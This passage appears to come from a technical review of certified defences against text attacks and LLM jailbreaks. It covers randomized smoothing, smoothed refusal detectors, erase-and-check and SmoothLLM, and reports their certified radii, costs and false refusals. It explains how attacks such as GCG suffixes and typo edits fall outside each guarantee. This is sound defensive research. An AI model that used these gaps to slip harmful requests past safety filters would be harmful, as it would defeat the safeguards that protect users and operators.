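*CERT-ED* repeats the experiment on five English text datasets with RoBERTa, a language model in the BERT family. For each noise rate, the researchers trained the model on shortened texts, then used 1,000 copies to classify each test text and 4,000 to compute its radius, with 95% confidence. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy on unaltered texts, then the median certified radius in words.

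| Dataset (average words) | No smoothing | *ψ* = 0.8 | *ψ* = 0.9 | *ψ* = 0.95 | *ψ* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, news topics (38) | 94.84% | 93.33%, 2 | 91.72%, 3 | 87.75%, 3 | 25.05%, 0 |
| Spam-assassin, spam emails (228) | 98.02% | 97.81%, 3 | 97.81%, 6 | 97.81%, 10 | 84.19%, 25 |
| IMDB, film reviews (231) | 93.47% | 89.60%, 1 | 88.26%, 2 | 85.58%, 3 | 68.02%, 6 |
| LUN, unreliable news (270) | 99.16% | 98.85%, 3 | 98.28%, 6 | 96.11%, 10 | 86.89%, 19 |
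| SatNews, satirical news (385) | 94.22% | 95.60%, 2 | 93.18%, 5 | 92.07%, 8 | 85.81%, 16 |
| Ceiling on the radius | – | 3 | 6 | 13 | 68 |

Text length explains much of the pattern. At a noise rate of 0.99, a satirical article keeps about four words, and the classifier is still right 86% of the time. An AG-News item usually keeps none, and accuracy falls to 25%, the same as guessing among four topics. Length also matters within AG-News. At a noise rate of 0.9, smoothing lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on the shortest quarter of the items and by 2.8 points on the longest quarter.

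The radius also depends on the task. Spam emails and film reviews have almost the same average length, but at a noise rate of 0.9 the median radius is 6 for the emails and 2 for the reviews. Spam contains many clues, any of which may be enough to identify it, whereas a review's sentiment can depend on a single "not". Harmful requests may be more like reviews, because one or two words often determine whether a request is harmful.

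With words split at spaces, a radius of 6 words covers any three character edits, and a radius of 3 covers any one. At a noise rate of 0.9, smoothing therefore certifies at least half of the AG-News items against any single character edit. LipsLev certified under 40% of them, and its accuracy on unaltered text was much lower. Smoothing is the stronger method here, although its certificates have a 5% risk of error.

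A median radius doesn't show how quickly certified accuracy falls as the number of edits grows. Zargarbashi and colleagues trained their own RoBERTa classifier for AG-News and certified it with the method from *CERT-ED*. Certified accuracy was 84.7% at one token edit, 75.2% at two, 60.3% at three, 38.2% at four and 14.5% at five. If these tokens are words, as in *CERT-ED*, the figure at two edits also means that about 75% of the items are classified correctly and certified against any one character edit.

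Masking did better than deletion on these short news items. At a noise rate of 0.9, RanMASK reached 92.43% accuracy and a median radius of 4, compared with 91.72% and 3 for deletion. *CERT-ED* attributes this to the mask symbols, which preserve the text's length and the position of each remaining word. This advantage would be useful for short requests, but RanMASK's radius counts only substitutions, so its guarantee doesn't cover the addition of even one space.

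Smoothing also helps against attacks that go beyond the certified radius. DeepWordBug, an attack that alters characters within words, reduced the unsmoothed classifier's accuracy to 43.5% on AG-News and 30.0% on the film reviews. With smoothing at a noise rate of 0.9, accuracy under attack was 56.9% and 49.9%, respectively. These figures are upper bounds on robustness.

### Delete more from longer texts

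A fixed noise rate is a compromise between short texts, which lose too much, and long texts, which could lose more. AdaptDel raises the rate with the number of words *n*:

*ψ*(*n*) = max(*ψ*ₘᵢₙ, 1 − *k*/*n*).

Copies of any sufficiently long text keep about *k* words on average. For film reviews, Huang and colleagues set *k* to 23 and the minimum noise rate to 0.9. A 1,000-word review then has a noise rate of 0.977, which raises its ceiling for substitutions from 6 to 29.

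This complicates the proof, because an insertion or deletion changes the length of the text and therefore the noise rate, so the shared copies no longer follow the same distribution for both texts. An altered text with a lower noise rate, for instance, produces more copies with many words and fewer with hardly any. The proof groups the shared copies by the number of words they keep and assumes the winning answer comes from the copies whose probability falls the most. It then checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to *r* edits. The result still depends only on the lengths of the texts and of their common subsequence, so this step takes less than 5% of the computing time.

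A variant called AdaptDel+ groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. Huang and colleagues tested both versions on four datasets. They again used RoBERTa, with 1,000 copies for the decision and 4,000 for the radius. The table gives accuracy on unaltered texts and the mean radius in words, counting the radius of a misclassified text as zero.

| Dataset | Fixed rate of 0.9 (CERT-ED) | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
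|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five-way review ratings | 58.57%, 0.75 | 56.98%, 0.99 | 56.22%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 88.26%, 2.35 | 87.99%, 2.86 | 88.06%, 2.77 |
| Spam-assassin | 97.81%, 5.03 | 97.73%, 6.25 | 96.93%, 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.20%, 4.94 | 97.88%, 5.65 | 95.09%, 10.69 |

The paper's headline figure is much larger, an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts that a typical certificate covers. Both descriptions are correct because the number of covered texts grows exponentially with the radius. With a vocabulary of 50,265 words, a 228-word email has about 11 million variants with one word substituted and about as many with one word inserted. Each further edit multiplies the total by several million, which adds six or seven digits. For the spam emails, the median count rose from about 10³⁹ with the fixed rate to about 10⁷³ with AdaptDel+. Those 34 extra digits correspond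 to about five more word edits, or two or three more character edits.

Much of this gain comes from deleting more words. The comparison uses a fixed deletion rate of 0.9, but *CERT-ED* also reports results for 0.95. At that rate, the median certificate for the spam emails covers about 10⁶⁷ texts, and accuracy is 97.81%, slightly higher than with AdaptDel+. The median certificate for AdaptDel+ is still larger by about six orders of magnitude, or one word edit. On LUN, the difference is between five and six orders of magnitude, and AdaptDel+ is again slightly less accurate.

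Short requests gain least from an adaptive rate. AdaptDel never goes below its minimum rate, so it treats a one-sentence request exactly as a fixed rate would. On Yelp, where many reviews are short, more than half of the test texts had no certificate at any radius above zero with either version. Smoothing also lowered accuracy there by more than ten percentage points, from 69.25%.

### The cost of thousands of copies

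Each certificate in these experiments required 5,000 runs of the base model. At a fixed rate of 0.9, *CERT-ED* reports that certifying a text on one data-centre graphics processor took 2.4 to 5.8 seconds with deletion and 4.0 to 17.8 seconds with RanMASK. Deletion is faster because the copies are shorter. AdaptDel+ took 1.8 to 2.5 seconds, after a one-off search of 8 to 12 hours for the best deletion rates. RoBERTa is much smaller than current language models, so a detector built from a large model would take far longer or need many more processors. A fixed list of test requests can be certified in advance, but the smoothed detector also has to run a vote on every request it receives.

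Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation needed for certification with a *proxy certificate*. They run the model on one randomly altered copy of the input and certify the decision if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, which they set using full certificates for a few hundred typical inputs. Certification then takes one run instead of about 2,000, plus 50 runs to reach the decision. On AG-News, certified accuracy fell from 84.7% to 66.3% at one edit and from 60.3% to 23.5% at three. The proxy certificates cover only insertions.

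The guarantee is also of a weaker kind, because it limits errors only on average. It allows for the worst permitted edit to each input and ensures that at most 5% of inputs, in expectation, will have an approved decision that an edit has reversed. As with *C-SafeGen*'s guarantee, an attacker can keep using one of the requests for which the proxy fails.

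## Certify a refusal detector: measured radii and their limits

Chen and colleagues turned four chat models into refusal detectors, smoothed them, and measured how many character substitutions the certificates cover. When the substitutions could be anywhere in the request, a detector built on GPT-4o had the highest average, 3.84 characters.

They tested 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection of about 500. For each request they made a million copies, altering each token or character with probability *β*, the noise rate. A purifier, in most tests a diffusion language model trained to restore noisy text, repaired each copy. The detector then labelled the copy "Safe" or "Unsafe". They used the number of unsafe labels to compute a lower bound on *p*, the share of all possible copies that the detector flags. Each bound, taken separately, holds with 99% confidence.

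The smoothed detector refuses a request if the share of flagged copies reaches a threshold *τ* of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about one copy in 21,700. *CERT-ED* did nearly the reverse for emails and film reviews, deleting 80% or more of the words and taking a majority vote. Harmful requests are too short for that much noise. With Llama-3-8B as the detector, raising the noise rate from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the average radius under masking from 1.82 tokens to 0.94, and raising it to 0.9 cut the radius to 0.12. Chen and colleagues therefore alter a tenth of the request and make up for the low noise with a very low threshold.

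### The worst case as a knapsack problem

A knapsack problem involves choosing among items that each have a weight and a value. Here the items are all the possible altered copies. A copy's weight is the probability of drawing it from the original request, and its value is the probability of drawing it from the attacker's version. The detector flags some set of copies with total weight *p*. The set's total value is the share of the attacker's copies that the detector flags, so the worst case is the set of weight *p* with the smallest total value.

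To find that set, Chen and colleagues sort the copies by the ratio of value to weight, then take them from the lowest ratio upwards until the weights add up to *p*, splitting the last copy if necessary. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the same ranking for noise on images. Nobody can prove a better bound from *p* alone, because a detector that behaves this badly could exist. A real detector can't flag a fraction of a copy, and a version of the problem with only whole copies gives a bound at least as good. But that version takes far too long to compute for real prompts, so all the reported radii come from the fractional one.

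Listing every copy would also take too long, but only the *d* positions the attacker changed affect the ratio, so copies can be grouped by ratio.

**Masking** produces two groups. If the masks hide all *d* changed positions, which happens with probability *β*ᵈ, the copy is equally likely to come from either request. Otherwise the attacker's version can't produce it. In the worst case, the detector flags all the copies in the second group and as few as possible in the first. The guaranteed share of flagged copies is then

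*p* − (1 − *β*ᵈ),

and the certified radius is log(1 − *p* + *τ*)/log *β*, rounded down. Suppose *β* is 0.25, the attacker substitutes two tokens and the detector flags 99% of the original's copies. The second group makes up 93.75% of the copies, which leaves 5.25% that are flagged and shared. The smoothed detector still refuses, because 5.25% is far above one in 21,700.

**Random replacement** swaps a token for any other token in a vocabulary of *V*, so a particular wrong token appears with probability *a* = *β*/(*V* − 1). At each changed position, a copy may match the original, match the attacker's version or match neither. If it differs from the original at *i* of the *d* positions and from the attacker's version at *j*, its ratio is (*a*/(1 − *β*))ʲ⁻ⁱ. The total weight of all such copies is

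C(*d*, *i*) C(*i*, *d* − *j*) (*V* − 2)ⁱ⁺ʲ⁻ᵈ *a*ⁱ (1 − *β*)ᵈ⁻ⁱ.

Random replacement can turn any request into any string of the same length. A detector that flags every possible copy of the original therefore also flags every copy of the attacker's version, so its radius is unlimited. This argument doesn't apply to masking, which can't turn every request into every string of the same length.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for the same *p*, *β* and *τ*, replacement never gives a smaller radius than masking unless nearly every token is replaced. But with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the advantage almost disappears. Of the twelve combinations of *p* and *β* they compared, only one gave different radii.

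### The measured radii

All the averages below are for a noise rate of 0.1 on the whole request. The last row is an estimate, from Chen and colleagues' annotations, of how many substitutions a request can take before some version of it becomes harmless.

| Detector | Replacement (characters) | Replacement (tokens) | Masking (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.84 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.24 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
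| Llama-3-8B | 3.16 | 1.54 | 1.82 |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.25 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Limit from meaning (annotated) | 4.04 | 2.12 | 2.12 |

The character column uses the random replacement from SmoothLLM, a defence that Robey et al. (2025) proposed for chat models. The token radii can't be converted into characters.

Masking did better than replacement for the two Llama detectors, although the theorem favours replacement when *p* is the same for both. In practice, *p* was slightly lower with replacement. Mask symbols mark where words are missing, but random replacements are unmarked, so the purifier has to infer which words are wrong.

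The choice of purifier matters at least as much as the detector. Chen and colleagues kept Llama-3-8B as the detector and tested four purifiers. Under masking, the average radius was 1.82 tokens with the diffusion model, 2.76 with GPT-4o, and zero with Vicuna or Llama-3. Vicuna often repeated its instructions instead of repairing the text, and Llama-3 sometimes returned "(no output)". Under replacement, GPT-4o reached only 1.42 because it altered too many words and often turned harmful ones into harmless ones. With early versions of the purifier's instructions, the model also sometimes refused to restore text it judged inappropriate.

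The detectors date from 2023 (Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B) and 2024 (Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o). Nobody appears to have published a character radius for a newer chat model. The box method of Kezins and colleagues gives no such radius. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) certifies a smoothed prompt classifier, but its radius is measured in token edits rather than character edits.

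### The ceiling set by the threshold

A better detector would not raise these radii by much. Under masking, the guaranteed share of flagged copies can't exceed *β*ᵈ, so the certificate needs *β*ᵈ to be at least *τ*. This gives

*d* ≤ log *τ*/log *β*.

When *τ* is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the right side is 4.3 for a noise rate of 0.1 and 7.2 for a noise rate of 0.25. The radius therefore can't exceed 4 at a noise rate of 0.1 or 7 at 0.25, even if the detector flags every copy.

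Certifying each additional substitution also requires much greater accuracy. At a noise rate of 0.1, the detector must flag just over 90% of the copies for a radius of 1, just over 99% for a radius of 2, just over 99.9% for a radius of 3 and about 99.995% for a radius of 4. A small drop in *p* can therefore reduce the certified radius by one edit.

The same formula explains why every average token radius fell to zero when Chen and colleagues recomputed the radii with higher thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5. One substitution leaves a guaranteed share of *p* − 0.9, which is at most 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 is impossible to reach. Reaching 0.1 would require the detector to flag every possible copy, and no sample can prove that it does.

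Random replacement has no such ceiling in theory, but the sample size imposes one. With a noise rate of 0.1 and 50,257 tokens, about two copies per million contain the attacker's token at a given position. If a million copies all receive the label "Unsafe", the 99% upper bound on the miss rate is still 4.6 per million. In the worst case, those misses include every copy with the attacker's token, and the guaranteed share falls to about 10%, as it does with masking.

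Single characters behave differently because there are fewer of them. With the 95 printable ASCII characters, about one copy in 940 contains the attacker's character. A detector that misses only 4.6 copies per million must flag nearly all the copies that contain it. The table applies the formulas, at a noise rate of 0.1, to a request for which the detector flags all million copies.

| Substitutions | Guaranteed share flagged, tokens (masking or replacement) | Guaranteed share flagged, characters (replacement) |
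|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 1% | 18.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| 5 | 0.0005% | 0.003% |

The threshold is 0.0046%, so the largest possible radius is 4 in both columns. For characters, ten million unanimous copies would be enough for a radius of 5. With one million copies, GPT-4o averages 3.84 characters, so a newer model could add at most 0.16.

### Attacks at the end of the request

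Chen and colleagues obtained larger radii in their suffix setting, with Llama-3-8B as the detector. This setting adds no noise to the first 10 tokens of the request and counts substitutions only in the text and padding after them.

| Noise rate | Masking (tokens) | Ceiling for masking | Replacement (tokens) | Replacement (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.87 | 4 | 3.72 | 2.93 |
| 0.25 | 6.57 | 7 | 6.41 | 5.26 |
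| 0.5 | 12.35 | 14 | 11.47 | 7.13 |

The token radii are close to the ceiling because the first 10 tokens often contain the harmful part of the request. The detector can usually still recognize the request when noise damages every later token. More noise therefore raises the radius here, but lowers it when the noise covers the whole request.

The attacks in the same paper add 20 tokens, and none of these radii reaches 20. Under masking, a radius of 20 would require a noise rate of at least 0.61. At a noise rate of 1, the detector can use only the first 10 tokens, and its radius is either zero or unlimited. An unlimited radius is also undesirable, because certain words added at the end can make a harmful request harmless.

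A suffix certificate must also hold for every suffix length up to its radius. Chen and colleagues describe a defence that always deletes the last two tokens. It is immune to suffixes of exactly two tokens but may fail against a suffix of one.

### What a threshold of one in 21,700 costs

Certifying all the configurations took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs, but much of this computation was unnecessary. Chen and colleagues recalculated the average token radius under masking for three of the detectors as if they had drawn fewer copies per request. The average was 1.64 with either a million or 100,000 copies, and 1.39 with 10,000.

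For short requests, masking doesn't require sampling. A 15-token request has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, masked versions, and running the detector once on each gives the exact share if the purifier and the detector always give the same output for the same text.

The larger computational burden comes when the detector is in use. If a harmful request is unaltered, the detector will usually flag one of the first two copies. An attacker's version may have a share of flagged copies only just above the threshold, and finding one then takes 21,700 copies on average, or 100,000 for a 99% chance of finding at least one. The system can't tell in advance which requests are attacks, so it has to draw 100,000 copies of every harmless request before letting it through. At 20 milliseconds per copy, that takes 33 minutes on one processor. At a hundredth of a cent per copy, it costs ten dollars.

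A higher threshold involves a much smaller tradeoff. The first two columns below give the averages for the same three detectors under masking, and the third is calculated from the threshold.

| Threshold | Average radius (tokens) | Copies needed to catch a request at the threshold with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 100,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1.39 | 46,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 4,600 |
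| 0.01 | 0.89 | 460 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 44 |

Raising the threshold to 0.01 cuts the number of copies by a factor of more than 200 and the radius by a little under half.

The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues don't solve this problem, because they only reduce the computation that certification needs. Their method bases each decision on 50 copies, which would almost never include a flagged copy when only one in 21,700 is flagged.

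### False refusals

Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by testing harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a set of questions for evaluating chat models. They drew 100,000 altered copies of each prompt. When the detector flags none of 100,000 copies, the 99% upper bound on the true share is

1 − 0.01^(1/100,000) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁵,

and they adopted this bound as the threshold. It is the lowest false-alarm rate that a sample of this size can rule out.

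In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues described the resulting false-positive rate as 0%. In their November 2026 revision, they state that the calibration doesn't establish this rate for harmless requests in general. They used the same prompts to choose the threshold and to check it, and the 99% confidence applies to each prompt separately.

Requests that merely sound dangerous are a harder test. If "Python" and "process" are one token each in "How do I kill a Python process?", a noise rate of 0.1 masks both words in 1% of the copies. The purifier might then fill the gap with a reference to a person. If this happens in only one of every 200 such copies, and the detector flags the result, the flagged share of all copies is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the system refuses the question. The detector is told to label unclear requests "Safe", which reduces this risk but doesn't help when the purifier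 has written a clear and harmful request.

False refusals also depend on how many flagged copies the system needs before it refuses. Suppose it refuses if the detector flags even one of 100,000 copies. A harmless request with a true share of one in a million is far below the threshold, but the system would still refuse it about 10% of the time. To bring that under 1%, the request's true share would have to be below one in ten million. Alternatively, the system could draw a million copies and refuse only if the detector flags more than, say, 20. This does a good job of separating requests above the threshold from those far below it, but it takes ten times as much computation.

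### A higher threshold for characters

Much of this drawback is avoidable for character substitutions. The guaranteed share was 99.6% after one character substitution, far above one half, so a certificate for one substitution can use an ordinary majority vote. Chen and colleagues reported the effect of higher thresholds only for their token methods, but their character results still provide considerable evidence about character substitutions.

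GPT-4o's average radius was 3.84 characters and the maximum was 4, so at least 42 of the 50 requests must have reached 4. With 95 characters and a noise rate of 0.1, a radius of 4 requires the detector to flag at least 99.98% of the copies. The formula guarantees that such a detector still flags at least 85% of the copies after any single substitution. A detector that decides by majority would therefore have been certified against one character substitution for at least 42 requests (84%).

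Such a detector needs about 7,800 unanimous copies to certify a request, instead of a million, and about a hundred to decide on one in use. It would refuse a harmless request only if half of the copies looked harmful. The drawback is a smaller radius, because the guarantee after a second substitution may be as low as 4%. For an operator screening live traffic, a radius of 1 with so few copies is probably more useful than a radius of 4 that takes 100,000 copies per request.

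### When a few edits make the request harmless

For some requests, a detector can't have a large radius without also refusing harmless requests. Let *K* be the smallest number of tokens someone must change to make a request harmless. A detector that judges every string correctly then has a radius of at most *K* − 1. For "how to make a bomb", changing the last word is enough, so *K* is 1 and the maximum radius is zero.

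Chen and colleagues estimated *K* for each of the 50 requests themselves, without a second set of annotations for comparison. These limits average 2.12 tokens and 4.04 characters. The character figure may be too high, because changing one letter can turn a harmful word into a harmless one, as with "bomb" and "comb".

This limit applies only to a perfect judge. A detector's radius can exceed it if the detector keeps flagging strings that are no longer harmful. With GPT-4o as the purifier, the average radius was 2.76 tokens, above the limit of 2.12. Chen and colleagues explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from the context even after the critical words are gone. The larger radius is as much a defect as an achievement because, if the annotations are right, the certificate for at least one of the requests proves that the detector refuses a harmless string.

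A second limit comes from the noise. With probability *β*ᴷ, the noise removes all *K* critical tokens, leaving nothing harmful to detect. If the detector never flags such copies, *p* is at most 1 − *β*ᴷ. If *β* is 0.1 and *K* is 3, for example, *p* is at most 99.9%. Under masking, a radius of 2 requires about 99.005% and a radius of 3 requires about 99.905%, so the radius is at most 2, which is *K* − 1. The two limits are therefore nearly the same for short requests. At a noise rate of 0.25, the limit from noise averages 2.10 tokens, compared with 2.12 for the limit from meaning. GPT-4o as a purifier avoids both limits by guessing the missing words.

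### Longer requests

Chen and colleagues repeated each request two, three or five times within the prompt to measure how the radius grows with length. Making the prompt harmless then requires changing the critical words in every repetition, so the limit that meaning sets on the radius rises quickly. The detector is again Llama-3-8B, and all figures are in tokens.

| Repetitions | Masking, *β* = 0.1 | Masking, *β* = 0.25 | Replacement, *β* = 0.1 | Replacement, *β* = 0.25 | Limit from noise (replacement, *β* = 0.25) | Limit from meaning |
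|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 1.54 | 1.06 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 4.20 | 3.22 | 3.26 | 4.54 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 5.90 | 3.82 | 5.34 | 6.16 | 8.36 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 6.84 | 3.94 | 6.62 | 7.96 | 14.60 |

The threshold is a better explanation for the widening gap between the last two columns than the noise. At a noise rate of 0.1, the radius levels off just below 4, and at 0.25 it approaches 7. These are the highest radii the threshold allows for any detector. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the noise, which they say is more likely to remove essential information from a longer request. That doesn't fit the experiment well, because repeating a request makes the noise less likely to remove every instance of its critical words. Longer requests could probably tolerate more noise, which would raise the limit on the radius, but the experiment stopped at a noise rate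 of 0.25.

Repeating the user's request before smoothing it doesn't help a defender, because one substitution by the attacker would then appear in all five repetitions. A radius of 6.84 would therefore cover only one substitution in the original request. Natural long prompts are also less favourable than repeated ones, since they may mention the harmful part only once.

Chen and colleagues suggest two ways to raise the limits. The first is to apply less noise to important words, but nobody has yet found a practical and provably tight certificate for noise that depends on the text. The second is to combine the detector's results on several related requests. Each additional result rules out some of the worst cases that a single share *p* allows, but the knapsack problem then becomes a linear program that may have no quick solution.

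### Insertions and deletions

None of these certificates covers an inserted or deleted character, so their Levenshtein radius is zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that covering such edits may require noise that randomly inserts and deletes characters.

Randomly deleting characters is enough to certify against edits of any kind, as *RS-Del* showed for malware. The radius of a refusal with a low threshold follows the same formula as for masking, with the deletion rate in place of *β*. Deleting a tenth of the characters and keeping the threshold at 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ would therefore allow a radius of up to 4 edits. A large model can probably recognize requests such as "Explan how someone could opn a lok witout havng its ey", but to reach a radius of 3, the detector would have to recognize more than 99.9% of such copies of a request. The experiments with random replacement don't show whether it could.

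Deletion also loses the advantage of the small alphabet. At a deletion rate of 0.1, one substitution lowers the guaranteed share to at most 10%, so a majority vote can't certify anything, and the system again needs a very low threshold and thousands of copies per request.

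## Check what other certified jailbreak defences assume

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Several defences against jailbreaks come with a mathematical guarantee, but none of them gives a Levenshtein radius above zero. Some of the guarantees cover only added text, others hold only for attacks with an assumed weakness, and one uses a faulty formula. Their figures can still look far better than the radii of two to four edits in the previous section. One defence certifies 92% of harmful requests against 20 added tokens, and another reports an average radius of 14.6 tokens.

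### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced *erase-and-check*. This method uses a *safety filter*, a classifier that labels text harmful or harmless, to check the prompt and shortened versions of it with up to *d* tokens erased. If the filter labels any of these texts harmful, the system refuses.

Suppose an attacker adds six tokens to the end of a harmful request. When the detector erases the last six tokens, the original request remains. If the filter flags the original, the detector must flag the longer prompt too, whatever the six tokens are. A single check of the original request certifies it against every suffix of up to *d* tokens. If the filter's answers are partly random, the detector flags the longer prompt at least as often as the filter flags the original.

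The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests, and measuring it requires no attacks. It was 92% on the 520 requests in AdvBench with the chat model Llama 2 as the filter. A trained classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, flagged all 120 test requests, though a classifier with a true rate of 98% could still do that. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, gives the figure as 99%.

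This result depends on refusing after a single flag. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same shortened texts can't certify a suffix longer than half of *d*. Chen and colleagues' threshold of one flagged copy in 21,700 has a similar purpose, but erase-and-check needs no random sampling because it checks every shortened text.

The certified accuracy stays the same however large *d* is, but the number of checks grows. Harmful requests in AdvBench average about 16 tokens. The table shows how many texts the filter must check if an attacker adds 20 tokens to a request of that length.

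| Where the attacker may add tokens | What the detector erases | Texts to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | The last 1 to 20 tokens | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | Every block of up to 20 tokens | 531 |
| Scattered anywhere | Every set of up to 20 tokens | About 55 billion |

Kumar and colleagues erased at most six scattered tokens. With the DistilBERT filter, checking a harmless prompt took an average of 0.32 seconds when they erased up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for up to four and 28.11 seconds for up to six. Erasing blocks of up to 30 tokens took only 0.30 seconds.

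Kumar and colleagues also tried faster versions. One that checks a random 30% of the shortened texts caught more than 90% of attack prompts with suffixes of up to 20 tokens. It has no certificate, because the original request may be among the texts it skips.

More checks also make a false refusal more likely. If the filter wrongly flagged one shortened text in 1,000, independently each time, a harmless prompt would have a 2% chance of refusal with 21 checks and a 41% chance with 531. In the tests, when the detector erased up to 20 tokens from the end, it correctly labelled 97% of harmless prompts with the Llama 2 filter and 98% with DistilBERT. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when the detector erased blocks from anywhere. DistilBERT still reached 98.3% with blocks of up to 30 tokens, probably because Kumar and colleagues had trained it to recognize shortened harmless prompts as harmless.

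These harmless prompts were easy questions written by ChatGPT, such as how solar energy works. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that erase-and-check did much more damage on a benchmark of harmless instructions with detailed requirements. It reduced the accuracy of the chat model Vicuna from 38.1% to 19.3%, and that of GPT-3.5 from 63.2% to 47.2%. Lin, Niu and colleagues propose a competing defence, but such large drops suggest that the original tests understated the problem.

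### Why typos fall outside, and a possible extension

The proof depends on erasing the attacker's additions to recover the original request. If the attacker changes "how to make a bomb" to "how to make a bpmb", erasing the misspelled word leaves "how to make a", and no other erasure restores "bomb". Erasing also can't restore a character the attacker deleted.

Even an inserted character can fall outside the guarantee, because the detector erases whole tokens. In the earlier example, "youneg" became the tokens "you" and "neg", and erasing one or both doesn't restore "young". Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself for future work.

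The idea can be extended to all character edits by erasing characters instead of tokens. For a radius of 1, the detector would check the text it receives and every version of it with one character missing. The argument depends on the edit:

- If the attacker inserted a character, erasing it restores the original request.
- If the attacker substituted a character, erasing the new one leaves the original request with one character missing.
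- If the attacker deleted a character, the received text is already the original request with one character missing.

An operator could therefore certify a request by running a deterministic filter on the original and on every version with one character erased. If the filter flags them all, the detector refuses every string within one edit of the request, in any alphabet. The same argument works for *r* edits if the filter flags every version with up to *r* characters erased.

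For a 60-character request and a radius of 1, certification takes 61 runs of the filter, and screening an altered version takes at most 62. For a radius of 2, certification takes 1,831 runs and screening takes at most 1,954. At 20 milliseconds per run, screening at radius 2 takes up to 39 seconds. Exhaustive checking required 11,436 strings at radius 1 and about 65 million at radius 2.

Kumar and colleagues did not test such a detector, and its value would depend on how reliably the filter recognizes requests with missing characters. Like any detector with a certified radius of 1, it would also have to refuse harmless questions one edit away from a certified request, such as a question with "comb" where the request has "bomb".

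### SmoothLLM and fragile suffixes

SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt and randomly alters a share *q* of the characters in each. The model replies to every copy, and a judge labels each reply as harmful or harmless. SmoothLLM then returns a reply that has the majority label.

Robey et al. designed this defence after observing that many attack suffixes are fragile. They studied GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an attack that uses a model's gradients to search for a suffix, usually a meaningless string. Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both figures to below 1% when it replaced characters at random and used more than six copies.

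The guarantee turns this observation into an assumption. Robey et al. call a suffix *k-unstable* if the attack fails exactly when at least *k* of the suffix's characters change. Let *α* be the probability that a randomly altered copy produces a harmless reply. For a *k*-unstable suffix, *α* is the probability that the random alterations change at least *k* of its characters, which follows from the lengths of the prompt and the suffix. With *N* copies, the defence succeeds with probability

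Σₜ C(*N*, *t*) *α*ᵗ(1 − *α*)ᴺ⁻ᵗ,

where *t* runs from *N*/2, rounded up, to *N*.

This formula gives the chance of blocking one attack prompt with a known weakness, but it doesn't cover every string within some distance of a request. An attacker can look for a suffix that survives more changes. Chen and colleagues' character radius from the previous section is for the same kind of noise, but it doesn't depend on the attack having a known weakness.

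The assumption is also strong, because it requires the attack to fail with every suffix of the same length that differs from the original in at least *k* characters. If an attacker finds two working suffixes for the same request that have the same length and differ in at least *k* characters, neither is *k*-unstable. A randomized search could easily find such a pair on separate runs.

Small edits are the worst case for SmoothLLM. If a 60-character prompt ends with one added character and the attack depends entirely on it, altering 10% of the prompt changes six characters and leaves the attack intact in about 90% of the copies. With ten copies, the formula gives SmoothLLM about a 0.2% chance of stopping the attack. A long, fragile suffix is much easier to disrupt because random changes are likely to hit it somewhere.

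Robey et al. also tested an attack designed for SmoothLLM. They couldn't compute gradients through the defence, so they optimized suffixes against an approximation of it and tried them on the real system. These suffixes were no more successful than ordinary GCG suffixes. This result is encouraging, but it gives only an upper bound on robustness.

The altered copies make answers less accurate. With 5% of characters altered and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. In tests by Lin, Niu and colleagues, SmoothLLM cut Vicuna's accuracy on harmless instructions from 38.1% to 19.8% and GPT-3.5's from 63.2% to 44.0%.

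Robey et al. describe a variant that avoids this loss by sometimes answering the original prompt, and they report similar robustness for it. That result is hard to explain under the printed rule, which has the variant answer the original prompt whenever at least one altered copy produces a harmless reply. A fragile attack would therefore usually reach the model intact. The formula above doesn't apply to this variant.

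### A fitted probability instead of certain failure

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks stop working after a certain number of changes. They altered attack prompts for Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that the success rate fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. They therefore call a suffix *(k, ε)-unstable* if the attack succeeds with probability at most *ε* once at least *k* of its characters have changed.

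In their worked example, an operator wants to block GCG attacks on Llama 2 with at least 95% probability. The prompt has 240 characters, and the last 100 are the attack suffix. SmoothLLM alters 10% of the prompt, or 24 characters. The operator accepts an *ε* of 0.05.

The fitted success rate after *i* changes to the suffix is

0.292e^(−0.376*i*) + 0.013.

It falls to 0.05 at *i* = 5.49, so *k* is 6. On average, 10 of the 24 altered characters are in the suffix, and the probability that at least six are is 97.8%. A copy is therefore harmless with probability at least

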